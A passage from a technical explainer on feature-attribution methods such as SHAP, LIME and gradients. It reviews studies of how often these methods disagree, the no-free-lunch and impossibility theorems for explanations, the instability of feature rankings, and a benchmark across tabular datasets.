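| Rank correlation | Closeness of the two full rankings | 0.6 |

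The last measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ],

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Income and savings each move two places, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / 120 = 0.6. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The same two explanations therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. The measures also have different chance levels. If a dataset has seven features and k is 5, two random rankings share 71% of their top five features on average and never less than 60%, so a feature agreement of 0.75 is barely better than chance. Two random rankings put the same feature in a given position only 14% of the time.

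### Agreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME and KernelSHAP with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and gradient times input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value). For methods that depend on random sampling, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement they found.

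Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network on each of their two tabular datasets. COMPAS has seven features of criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial risk score would be high or low. German Credit has 20 features of loan applicants. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several predictions. Disagreement was similar or stronger on German Credit, and the same was true of neural networks compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features give two rankings more ways to differ.

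The third dataset was news text, which a neural network sorted into four topics. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They conclude that methods disagree more on text than on tables, but some of that gap arises because matches by chance are rarer when there are more items to rank. Two random rankings of 44 words would match in a given position about 2% of the time, compared with 14% for seven features.

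Images gave the opposite result for LIME and KernelSHAP. On 1,449 photographs, the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The features were regions from hand-annotated object outlines, so a photograph may have had only a few to rank. Agreement largely disappeared when the gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Agreement on images therefore cannot be called high or low without specifying what counts as a feature.

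### What practitioners do about conflicting explanations

Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network. Participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure doesn't measure how often methods conflict in general. Participants then chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time, and in 38% of cases they said that the choice depends. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned which explanation matched the participant's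 intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, or 12 people. The sample is too small to estimate how the profession behaves. Choosing by intuition is still a poor habit, because an explanation that exposes a flaw in a model may well look wrong.

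### The same methods on different datasets

Krishna and colleagues did not cover partial dependence or ALE. Kim reports results for both, along with SHAP and LIME, in the abstract of a 2026 comparison. The comparison used three tabular datasets: German Credit (1,000 applicants), a heart disease dataset (270 patients) and the Adult census data (48,842 people), used to predict income. The models were a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees and a logistic regression.

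The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.92 on the heart data to −0.47 on the census data, where features that SHAP ranked high tended to rank low under LIME. If the census ranking covered the 14 original columns, the exact figure deserves caution, because two unrelated rankings of 14 features have a correlation outside ±0.47 about one time in ten. The drop from 0.92 is much less likely to be due to chance.

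Part of the drop may come from LIME's explanations changing between runs. Kim repeated the explanations and compared the top three features between runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. In high-dimensional settings LIME scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 that two lists score when they share two of their three features, so a typical rerun replaced about one of the three. SHAP's ranks were stable in every condition. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it would not by itself turn a strong positive correlation into a consistently negative one.

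*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used the same census data to show how to separate noise from a real difference. Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people, then reran each explainer, changing only the random seed. The variation between reruns sets a noise floor, and any smaller difference is not evidence of a real difference. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP, although the two had different sampling budgets. Patel then grouped ages into bins in six different ways without changing the trained model. KernelSHAP's attribution to age moved by more than its noise floor in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. Without the reruns, LIME's other four changes would have looked like effects of the binning.

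Patel also notes that a software setting can change what LIME measures. By default, the standard software divides each continuous feature into quarters and reports the effect of being in a given quarter. With that option off, it reports a slope per standard deviation of the feature. Two studies that both used LIME may therefore have compared SHAP with different quantities.

Methods can also agree closely on which features matter but only weakly on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk model for which SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.43 for those eight features. SHAP and LIME therefore ordered 20 of the 28 pairs the same way, which with so few features is not statistically distinguishable from no relationship (p = 0.18). Even 0.43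 overstates the agreement, because it covers only the shared features. It excludes LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, which ranked eleventh under SHAP.

SHAP and partial dependence agreed more steadily in Kim's comparison, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90, and Kim recommends using them to check each other. Their agreement follows partly from how they are defined. If a model is a sum of separate feature effects, a feature's marginal SHAP value equals the height of its partial dependence curve at that point minus the curve's average. Both methods also have the weakness of querying the model at unrealistic inputs. For the earlier model g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), the centred partial dependence curves at (1,1) give the same inflated values as marginal SHAP, 5.5 and −5. Agreement between these methods is therefore weak evidence that either describes what the model does in practice.

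### Five explainers on five online courses

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, a study in education, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) compared how much explanations change with the dataset and with the method. They trained neural networks to predict who would pass five online courses from the Swiss university EPFL. Two were runs of the same signal processing course, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as the number of sessions or the share of videos replayed, or at least 420 inputs per student over the weeks covered.

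Swamy and colleagues explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP (another way of estimating Shapley values) and two counterfactual methods, which explain a prediction by altering the input. DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, and CEM looks for features that must be absent for it to hold. They converted every output to importance scores between 0 and 1, ignoring signs.

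They compared these scores in three ways. Principal component analysis compresses each long list of scores into two coordinates, so that similar explanations appear close together on a chart. Spearman's correlation compares the rankings. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the scores themselves, treated as shares of a total:

distance(P, Q) = √[ ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) ], where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

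The distance between two explanations is 0 when they give each feature the same share of the credit and 1 when they credit no feature in common. Suppose one explanation splits the credit between two features 90 to 10 and another splits it 60 to 40. Both rank the same feature first, so their rank correlation is 1, but their distance is 0.30.

On the chart, the explanations clustered by method rather than by course. The two SHAP variants nearly coincided on every course, as expected, since they estimate the same quantity. DiCE was close to them, while CEM and especially LIME were far away. Swamy and colleagues had expected LIME to be closer to SHAP than the counterfactual methods were. They attribute its distance from the other methods to sparseness, because LIME gave high scores to only a few inputs while SHAP spread them widely. A difference in spread raises the Jensen–Shannon distance even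 when two methods rank the same inputs highest. It can also lower the rank correlation, because the order among hundreds of near-zero scores is close to arbitrary.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer affects feature importance much more than the course does. The rankings varied somewhat between courses. On the microcontroller course, for instance, every method except LIME correlated strongly with the others, while on the first signal processing course DiCE was much closer to SHAP than to CEM. The five datasets were also much alike, since they came from the same university and were modelled using the same 42 behaviours and the same type of network. This is good evidence that switching explainers matters more than switching courses, but not that it matters more than switching from education to medicine.

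They also tried to find out which explanations were right, using the signal processing course, where the instructor had mapped which weeks build on which. For a model predicting performance on the week 5 assignment, LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave some weight to week 4, which teaches material that week 5 needs. For week 9, LIME gave its highest scores to week 9 itself and missed the earlier weeks that the map lists as prerequisites. However, this tests whether explanations fit the curriculum, not whether they fit the model. If the network predicted week 9 results mainly from behaviour in week 9, LIME was correct to score that week highest. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports that educators found explanations useful but also disagreed about which ones to trust.

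### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreement reveals little about the model. Two methods can differ in how they fill in missing features, which reference input they use, which path they follow from it, and how they alter the input. If they do, they compute different quantities, so their results shouldn't be expected to match. Sarpong and Commey propose that before reporting a conflict, analysts confirm that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare how the methods fill in values and which references they use, and measure each method's sampling error against a longer run. They count a difference as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

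Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be right. A data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues described a clear disagreement in which one explanation had bankruptcy contributing positively to a loan denial and another had it contributing negatively. But suppose a linear model adds 2 to the risk of denial for each past bankruptcy, the average applicant has 0.3 of them, and this applicant has none. The LIME slope is +2, because a bankruptcy would raise the risk. The SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6, because having none lowers this applicant's risk relative to the average. Multiplying the slope by the applicant's difference from the average number of bankruptcies gives the SHAP value.

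The results for gradient methods were also consistent with this argument. Across Krishna and colleagues' tabular tests, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both report slopes, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, which both report contributions. Methods consistently disagreed more when one reported slopes and the other contributions.

People can still draw very different conclusions from methods that measure different quantities. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations of a model that used over 200 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, SHAP ranked demographic features highest, and DiCE ranked triage measurements highest. A hospital might worry more about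 demographic bias if it ran only SHAP than if it ran only LIME.

Mothilal and colleagues distinguish necessary features from sufficient ones. A feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the prediction whatever values the other features took. In their example, a model outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. When all three features are 1, switching off x₁ changes the output, but switching off x₂ or x₃ alone does not. A method that tests one feature at a time therefore assigns zero importance to x₂ and x₃. SHAP, with zero as the reference value, assigns ⅔ to x₁ and ⅙ to each of the others, because switching on x₂ or x₃ changes the output when x₁ is on and the other is off.

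This example also shows that Sarpong and Commey's principle is too strong as they word it. The two methods alter the input differently, so on their account the gap between 0 and ⅙ should reflect only that difference. But the gap also reflects the fact that x₂ and x₃ can stand in for each other in the model. If the model had just added up its features, both methods would have given the same numbers. Strictly applied, the principle would also leave very little disagreement worth reporting, since two methods that matched in every respect could differ only through sampling error. A weaker version holds up better, in which disagreement is uninterpretable until the analyst knows what each method computes, but can then be evidence about the model.

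Kim's results also support this. SHAP and LIME are defined differently whatever the dataset, so their definitions explain why they can disagree, but not why their correlation was 0.92 on one dataset and −0.47 on another. Something else must determine how much the difference in definition matters, perhaps the shape of the fitted model, the dependence among the features or the noise in LIME. The heart and census data differ in both sample size and number of features, so comparing the two correlations cannot show which of these was responsible.

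## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out a best method?

Han and colleagues attribute disagreement between explanation methods solely to the different neighbourhoods over which they approximate the black box. They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for these methods and conclude that no universally best explanation exists. The theorem is correct, but it settles less about the choice between SHAP and LIME than its name suggests.

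### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues show that eight methods follow the same recipe. Each one alters the input at random and picks the simple model that best matches the black box on the altered copies:

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here f is the black box, x₀ is the input to explain, and G is the set of simple models allowed, which is the linear models for all eight methods. ξ is the random alteration, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at the altered input. It has to be valid, meaning that its average is zero only when f and g match throughout the neighbourhood. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

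| Method | How it alters the input | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds Gaussian noise of vanishing width | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Predictions |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
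| LIME | Sets random features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | Predictions |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Predictions |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero at a time | Drop in the prediction |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features. Matching slopes means minimising the squared difference between the gradients of f and g.

SmoothGrad illustrates the equivalence. A linear g has the same slopes w everywhere, so fitting it means finding the w closest to the gradients of f at all the noisy copies. The mean minimises the average squared error, so w is the average gradient, which is how SmoothGrad defines its explanation. C-LIME matches predictions instead of gradients, but with enough samples it converges to the same w, so the explanation depends on the neighbourhood and not on which of these two losses is used.

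Han and colleagues checked the equivalences by computing seven of the methods twice for 100 inputs, once with standard software and once by minimising the loss directly. The two versions of each method gave nearly the same results. LIME and KernelSHAP here replace a missing feature with zero, whereas much practical software fills in values from the data. The results below therefore apply to the zero-filling versions.

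### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a measure of how badly the simple models fit the black box as a whole:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x in X of ℓ(f, g, 0, x) ].

X is the set of all possible inputs, and ℓ(f, g, 0, x) is the loss at the input x itself. The formula takes each simple model's largest loss over all inputs, then selects the model for which that loss is smallest. If d is large, even the best simple model has a large loss at some input.

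Now take any explanation g* that fits well on its own neighbourhood Z₁, with a loss of at most ε everywhere in it. According to the theorem, there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ around the same input where

max over Z₂ of ℓ(f, g*, x₀, ξ) ≥ d(f, G).

The proof constructs Z₂:

1. Among all possible inputs, find the one where g* has its largest loss. Call it x_adv.
2. Let Z₂ be the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, with every point on it equally likely.
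3. The largest loss on this line is the loss at x_adv, because no input anywhere has a larger one.
4. That loss is the worst case of g*. Since g* belongs to G, its worst case cannot be milder than the mildest in G, which is d(f, G).

These steps don't use ε, so the conclusion holds for bad explanations as well as good ones. Han and colleagues add that the result also applies to discrete inputs. The proof needs a small change in that case, because a straight line between two lists of ones and zeros passes through points with values in between. Letting Z₂ contain only x₀ and x_adv fixes this.

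If the black box is itself one of the simple models, d(f, G) is zero, so the theorem's lower bound on the loss is also zero, which is no restriction.

### A parabola explained by straight lines

Let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 3, let the input to explain be x = 1, and let the loss be the absolute difference between f and a straight line. The tangent at 1 is 2x − 1. The chord joining the two ends of the curve is 3x.

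| Line | Error at x = 1 | Largest error on [0, 3] | Average error on [0, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0 | 4, at x = 3 | 1 |
| Chord, 3x | 2 | 2.25, at x = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowered chord, 3x − 9/8 | 0.875 | 1.125, at x = 0, 1.5 and 3 | 0.69 |

No line has a largest error below 9/8, or 1.125. Let e(x) be f(x) minus the line. The line cancels out of e(0) − 2e(1.5) + e(3), whatever its slope and height, leaving 0 − 4.5 + 9 = 4.5. If no error is larger than m in size, this combination is at most 4m, so m is at least 4.5/4 = 9/8, which is d(f, G).

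For the tangent, the proof gives x_adv = 3 and the neighbourhood from 1 to 3, where the largest error is 4. For the chord, it gives x_adv = 1.5 and the neighbourhood from 1 to 1.5, where the largest error is 2.25. Both errors exceed 9/8, as the proof guarantees.

The table also shows a mismatch between the theorem, which concerns the largest loss in a neighbourhood, and the eight methods, which all minimise the average loss. Ranking explanations by largest loss can give the opposite order to ranking them by average loss. Over the whole interval, for example, the tangent has a larger maximum error than the chord but a smaller average error.

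### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to each explanation separately, so it does not show that two explanations must each have a lower error than the other on some neighbourhood. For example, the theorem applies to both the chord and the line 3x + 1, but the line's error is exactly 1 larger than the chord's at every point from 0 to 3, so the chord has a lower error on every neighbourhood.

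The tangent and the chord are each more accurate at some inputs, since the chord is exact at 0 and 3 and the tangent is exact at 1. But the tangent is closer to the curve everywhere between about 0.22 and 2.28. If the inputs users care about all fall in that range, the tangent is the better approximation in every neighbourhood they will encounter.

The theorem also concerns a single explanation, g*, rather than the method that produced it. It keeps g* fixed while the neighbourhood changes, whereas someone using LIME can change its width setting and get a new g* for the new neighbourhood. Han and colleagues accept this, saying that once the user has specified the neighbourhood and the loss, the best explanation is the one that minimises that loss there.

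Han and colleagues' theorem takes its name from the classical no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory and optimisation, which average over all possible problems. Suppose a program has to predict two unseen labels, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Whatever it predicts, it gets one of the two right on average, so all programs tie. Han and colleagues' theorem does not average over problems and does not produce a tie. Even under the classical theorems, one program can consistently win in practice, because real problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones.

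A practical comparison would need an average over inputs that actually occur. The usual measure, neighbourhood fidelity, explains a real input x and then tests the explanation on altered copies x′:

NF = E[ ( f(x′) − g_x(x′) )² ].

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, propose swapping the two roles. Their mirrored version builds the explanation at an altered copy and tests it on the real input:

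MNF = E[ ( f(x) − g_x′(x) )² ].

When features depend on one another, explanations can score well on the ordinary measure by fitting the black box's erratic behaviour at unrealistic inputs, but the mirrored measure evaluates them only at real inputs. Researchers must still choose a neighbourhood width, and Li and colleagues generally expect wider neighbourhoods to give larger errors because each explanation has to extrapolate farther. With the width fixed, each method gets a single score per dataset. The no-free-lunch theorem does not prevent the same method from scoring best every time, so only benchmarks can show how often that happens.

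The theorem does not depend on the field of application. It would apply to a credit model and a medical model in the same way, so it gives no reason to expect SHAP to do better on one and LIME on the other.

The theorem also doesn't cover permutation importance, because a single error score per feature is not a function that could approximate f. Partial dependence is not among the eight methods either, but the proof extends to it if the curves are added together to make a simple model. In the first section's example, f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, adding the two partial dependence curves and subtracting the average prediction gives a model that is off by exactly 1 at all four inputs. No sum of separate feature effects can have a smaller worst-case error, by the same kind of cancellation as for the parabola. The theorem therefore guarantees that partial dependence fails somewhere in this example, even though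 no explanation of its type could do better.

### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose a test they call model recovery for the case the theorem doesn't cover. If the black box is itself a linear model, the explanation should reproduce that model.

Methods that add noise pass this test for continuous inputs, but methods that multiply the input or switch parts of it off do not. If f = Σ wᵢxᵢ and zᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, the altered prediction is Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ, so the coefficient on zᵢ is wᵢxᵢ rather than wᵢ. In the earlier example of f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, the plain gradient gives 3 and 1, while LIME and KernelSHAP give 3 and 10.

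Han and colleagues confirmed this on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, is for predicting life expectancy in 193 countries and has 2,938 records with 20 continuous features, such as health spending and infant mortality. The second is for predicting whether applicants for home equity credit kept up with payments and has 9,871 applications with 24 features. They explained a linear regression on the first dataset and a logistic regression on the second, at 100 inputs each. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the models' weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered the weights multiplied by the feature values.

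Calling the second group a failure seems harsh, because a contribution is as legitimate an answer as a slope, and dividing it by the feature's value gives the slope unless that value is zero. Han and colleagues note that these methods would recover the weights with a small change to the loss, which is to evaluate the simple model at the altered input instead of at the ones and zeros.

In a second example, which shows a more serious weakness, f(x) = sin(πx) and the input is x = 1. With a reference value of zero, LIME and KernelSHAP query the model only at x = 1 and x = 0. The output is zero at both points, so they assign the feature zero effect, although the model's output varies between −1 and 1. The plain gradient at x = 1 is −π, so it detects the effect. Changing the reference value to 0.5, where the output is 1, would also reveal it.

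Han and colleagues use this test to recommend methods according to the set of possible inputs, which is the mathematical sense of "domain". They recommend SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or C-LIME for continuous inputs. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also qualify there once their loss is modified. They recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary inputs. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for other discrete inputs, such as a count of previous loans.

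This is the closest they come to naming a best method for each domain, but the best method also depends on the type of model. Decision trees and forests make predictions in flat steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. SmoothGrad averages those zeros, so it gives no information either. Of their three first choices, only C-LIME would be useful on a forest with continuous inputs.

### Two kinds of perturbation, two sets of winners

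Han and colleagues also ran an experiment to illustrate the theorem. For each dataset, they trained the simple regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers. They explained 100 predictions with each method, ranked the features, and changed either the top k or the bottom k. In one version of the test they replaced those features with zero, and in the other they added Gaussian noise to them. The prediction should change a lot when the top features are changed and very little when the bottom ones are.

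LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added noise. The pattern held for top and bottom features, for both datasets and across the models. Han and colleagues present the results as curves, without a table of scores, so the size of the differences is harder to judge than the pattern.

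They conclude that the perturbations used in an evaluation directly determine how well each method performs. The experiment strongly supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the pattern also appeared for linear regression, where d(f, G) is zero and the theorem does not rule out a best method. A simpler cause, which Picard and colleagues identified for baselines, is enough to explain the pattern there. In a linear model, zeroing features favours rankings by weight times value, and adding noise favours rankings by weight alone. Each group of methods produces one of these rankings and does best on the matching test.

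In this experiment, the winning methods did not depend on the dataset. For a given type of perturbation, the same group of methods won on both life expectancy and home credit, and the winners changed only when the type of perturbation changed. However, two datasets are too few to generalise from.

### SHAP and the direction of an effect

Han and colleagues' theorem applies equally to all eight methods, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit only for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, provided that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Completeness is the summing property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, except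 that any reference level can replace the average prediction. A method is linear if the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Let x be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 1 + 3x when x is at most 0, and 1 − x when x is above 0.

Both models average zero over the data, and both output 0.5 at x = 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the prediction minus the average, so SHAP gives 0.5 for both. But raising x slightly from 0.5 increases f and decreases g. Because the attributions are identical, a rule that uses only the attribution has the same probability p of outputting "increasing" for either model. It is correct for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across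 the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

The plain gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it answers this question correctly. It would fail on a question about larger changes, because a model's slope can change just beyond the input. The example therefore favours the gradient over SHAP for one question about the model, not for a particular field or dataset.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that attribute predictions to groups of features, calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody expects a linear explanation to capture a model with many linear pieces. But the problem can arise with only two pieces, as in the example above. The paper's stronger point is that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to whole groups.

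### Rankings of correlated features

Correlation causes another problem when someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- **Faithful:** it puts features in the same order as the model's own importance scores.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
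- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that order a pair of correlated features in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put one of the pair first, say A above B. If the ranking is stable, A stays above B for every model. But B has the higher score in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. They also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

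The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that the order of two features can reverse, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order under SHAP differed in 48% of pairs of retrained models. In a set of consumer loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much. Reversals require features that are similar in importance as well as correlated.

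Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order more than 10% of the time. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. So the number of features strongly affects how far any ranking from a single model can be trusted.

The theorem does not rank explanation methods, because it applies to any importance score. However, when Caraker and colleagues compared two methods on the breast cancer data, 180 of the 435 feature pairs (41%) were unstable under TreeSHAP and 396 (91%) under permutation importance. They suggest that SHAP's averaging over combinations of features reduces the variation.

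Part of the instability arose because each retrained model also had a different test set. In a separate run with one fixed test set, the share of pairs unstable under SHAP fell from 37% to 23%. Permutation importance uses the test outcomes as well as the test inputs, so a fixed test set could change its figure even more. Of the 180 pairs unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, and the researchers take this as a sign that correlation is the common cause. But if 91% of all pairs are unstable under permutation importance, about 164 of the 180 would overlap by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' reversal rates is better evidence.

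Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of many retrained models and report a tie where the order remains uncertain. For the two nucleus measurements, averages of 25 models changed order 30% of the time, and averages of 50 models never did. The second result is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models and every average of 50 would have been the same. By their own formula, it would take about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%. An average over retrained models describes the training procedure, so a bank that has to explain one model's decision may still need that model's own attributions.

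### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation adds to the prediction it accompanies. They represent the user's background knowledge as a class F of models that the black box might be. After seeing the prediction at x₀, and then the explanation, the user can narrow this class in two steps:

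F_predict = all models in F with the same prediction at x₀

F_explain = all models in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀.

An explanation is informative if it restricts what the model might do on other inputs. More precisely, if we sample inputs at random, there must be a positive probability that some pattern of predictions on them is possible under F_predict but impossible under F_explain.

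| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with bounded gradients that cannot change too fast |
| SHAP with marginal filling | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
| Counterfactual without a guarantee that it is the nearest | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
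| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | – | Decision trees of any depth |

Marginal filling replaces some features of x₀ and keeps others, so the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other inputs almost surely shares no exact value with x₀. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled input in a tiny region and give it any prediction without changing the SHAP values at x₀. Those values therefore don't rule out any set of predictions for the sample.

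This proof depends on continuous features. It would not carry over to a table of yes-or-no answers, because most rows would share some values with x₀.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, which is a problem for the common practice of averaging explanations to describe the whole model. The result holds even for models that are sums of separate feature effects, as long as each effect can be an arbitrarily deep tree. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models, so an explanation can be correct for one input and still be uninformative about others.

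Dependence between features can make SHAP uninformative. For functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, SHAP is informative when the data cover the whole space, but not when two features are always equal and the functions average zero. This happens because marginal SHAP uses the model's outputs at inputs that never occur, which is also why the earlier models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) had different SHAP values despite identical predictions on real data.

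Under this strict standard, an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging a model, where a good guess may be enough. They worry more about legal and safety-critical uses, where people need to draw reliable conclusions.

These results give little reason to prefer SHAP to gradients, since both are uninformative for complex models and informative for simple enough ones. A nearest counterfactual is more informative because every input closer to x₀ must have the same label as x₀, but practical search algorithms rarely guarantee finding the nearest one. Telling the recipient how complex the model is may help more than switching methods. For example, if a bank discloses that its decision tree has a depth of at most 10, a SHAP explanation becomes informative in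 this sense. However, such a tree can still have 1,024 end points, and the theorem does not measure how much one explanation reveals about them.

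## Does one method win across many tabular datasets?

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, kept the metrics and their settings fixed across about 50 tabular datasets, which makes it possible to count how often each explanation method comes first. Forty-five datasets came from one public collection and eight from another, and the tasks included both classification and predicting a number. The researchers trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model on each dataset, explained samples of 1,000 test inputs, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

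On the neural networks, they compared LIME, Shapley value sampling, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLift, which passes a prediction's difference from a reference value back through the layers of a network. Boosted trees have no useful gradients, so they compared only LIME, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP on those. The table shows the share of datasets on which the leading methods came first.

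| Metric | Neural networks, six methods | Boosted trees, three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, threshold performance | Shapley value sampling, over 59% on each | Shapley value sampling, similar |
| Monotonicity | Shapley value sampling 33%, DeepLift 32%, LIME 28% | Shapley value sampling, over 70% |
| Infidelity | Plain gradient 45% | LIME and Shapley value sampling, 38% each |
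| Max-sensitivity | Plain gradient 52%, Shapley value sampling 38% | Shapley value sampling 62% |
| Sparseness | LIME 73% | LIME 100% |
| Complexity | LIME 62%, DeepLift 35% | LIME 100% |

Threshold performance measures how fast the model's performance drops as a growing share of the top-ranked features is set to zero. Monotonicity measures whether higher-ranked features change the prediction more.

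### Winning often and winning everywhere

On the four metrics in the first row, no method other than Shapley value sampling came first on more than 12% of datasets with neural networks. If all six methods were equally good, each would come first on about 17%, so chance can't explain Shapley value sampling's 59%. It would have been a good choice on an unknown dataset for someone who cared about those four metrics. But 59% of 53 datasets is about 31, so another method did better on up to 22. Sithakoul and colleagues do not analyse what those datasets had in common.

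Some of the other shares are close to the one third we would expect if the three methods were equally good. For example, the two 38% shares for infidelity on boosted trees show no clear leader.

All four metrics replace features with zero, and Han and colleagues found that this kind of test favours methods that report contributions. The plain gradient, which reports slopes, did best on infidelity, for which Sithakoul and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs. So the large benchmark shows the same pattern seen earlier on two datasets, and part of the 59% comes from the choice of test.

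Counting first places ignores the size of the margin. On a dataset of diamonds with nine features, Shapley value sampling had the best comprehensiveness for both models. With the neural network, it scored 0.110 and integrated gradients scored 0.105. With boosted trees, it scored 0.199 and LIME scored 0.197. The standard deviations over the five seeds were 0.004 and 0.005 for the neural network and about 0.01 for boosted trees, so LIME could easily come first on boosted trees with new seeds.

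A method can win on most datasets and still have a lower average score. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.01 on six datasets and loses by 0.10 on the other four. A wins on 60% of the datasets, but its average score is 0.034 lower than B's. A user who wants to avoid bad explanations would prefer B.

### Two estimates of the same Shapley values

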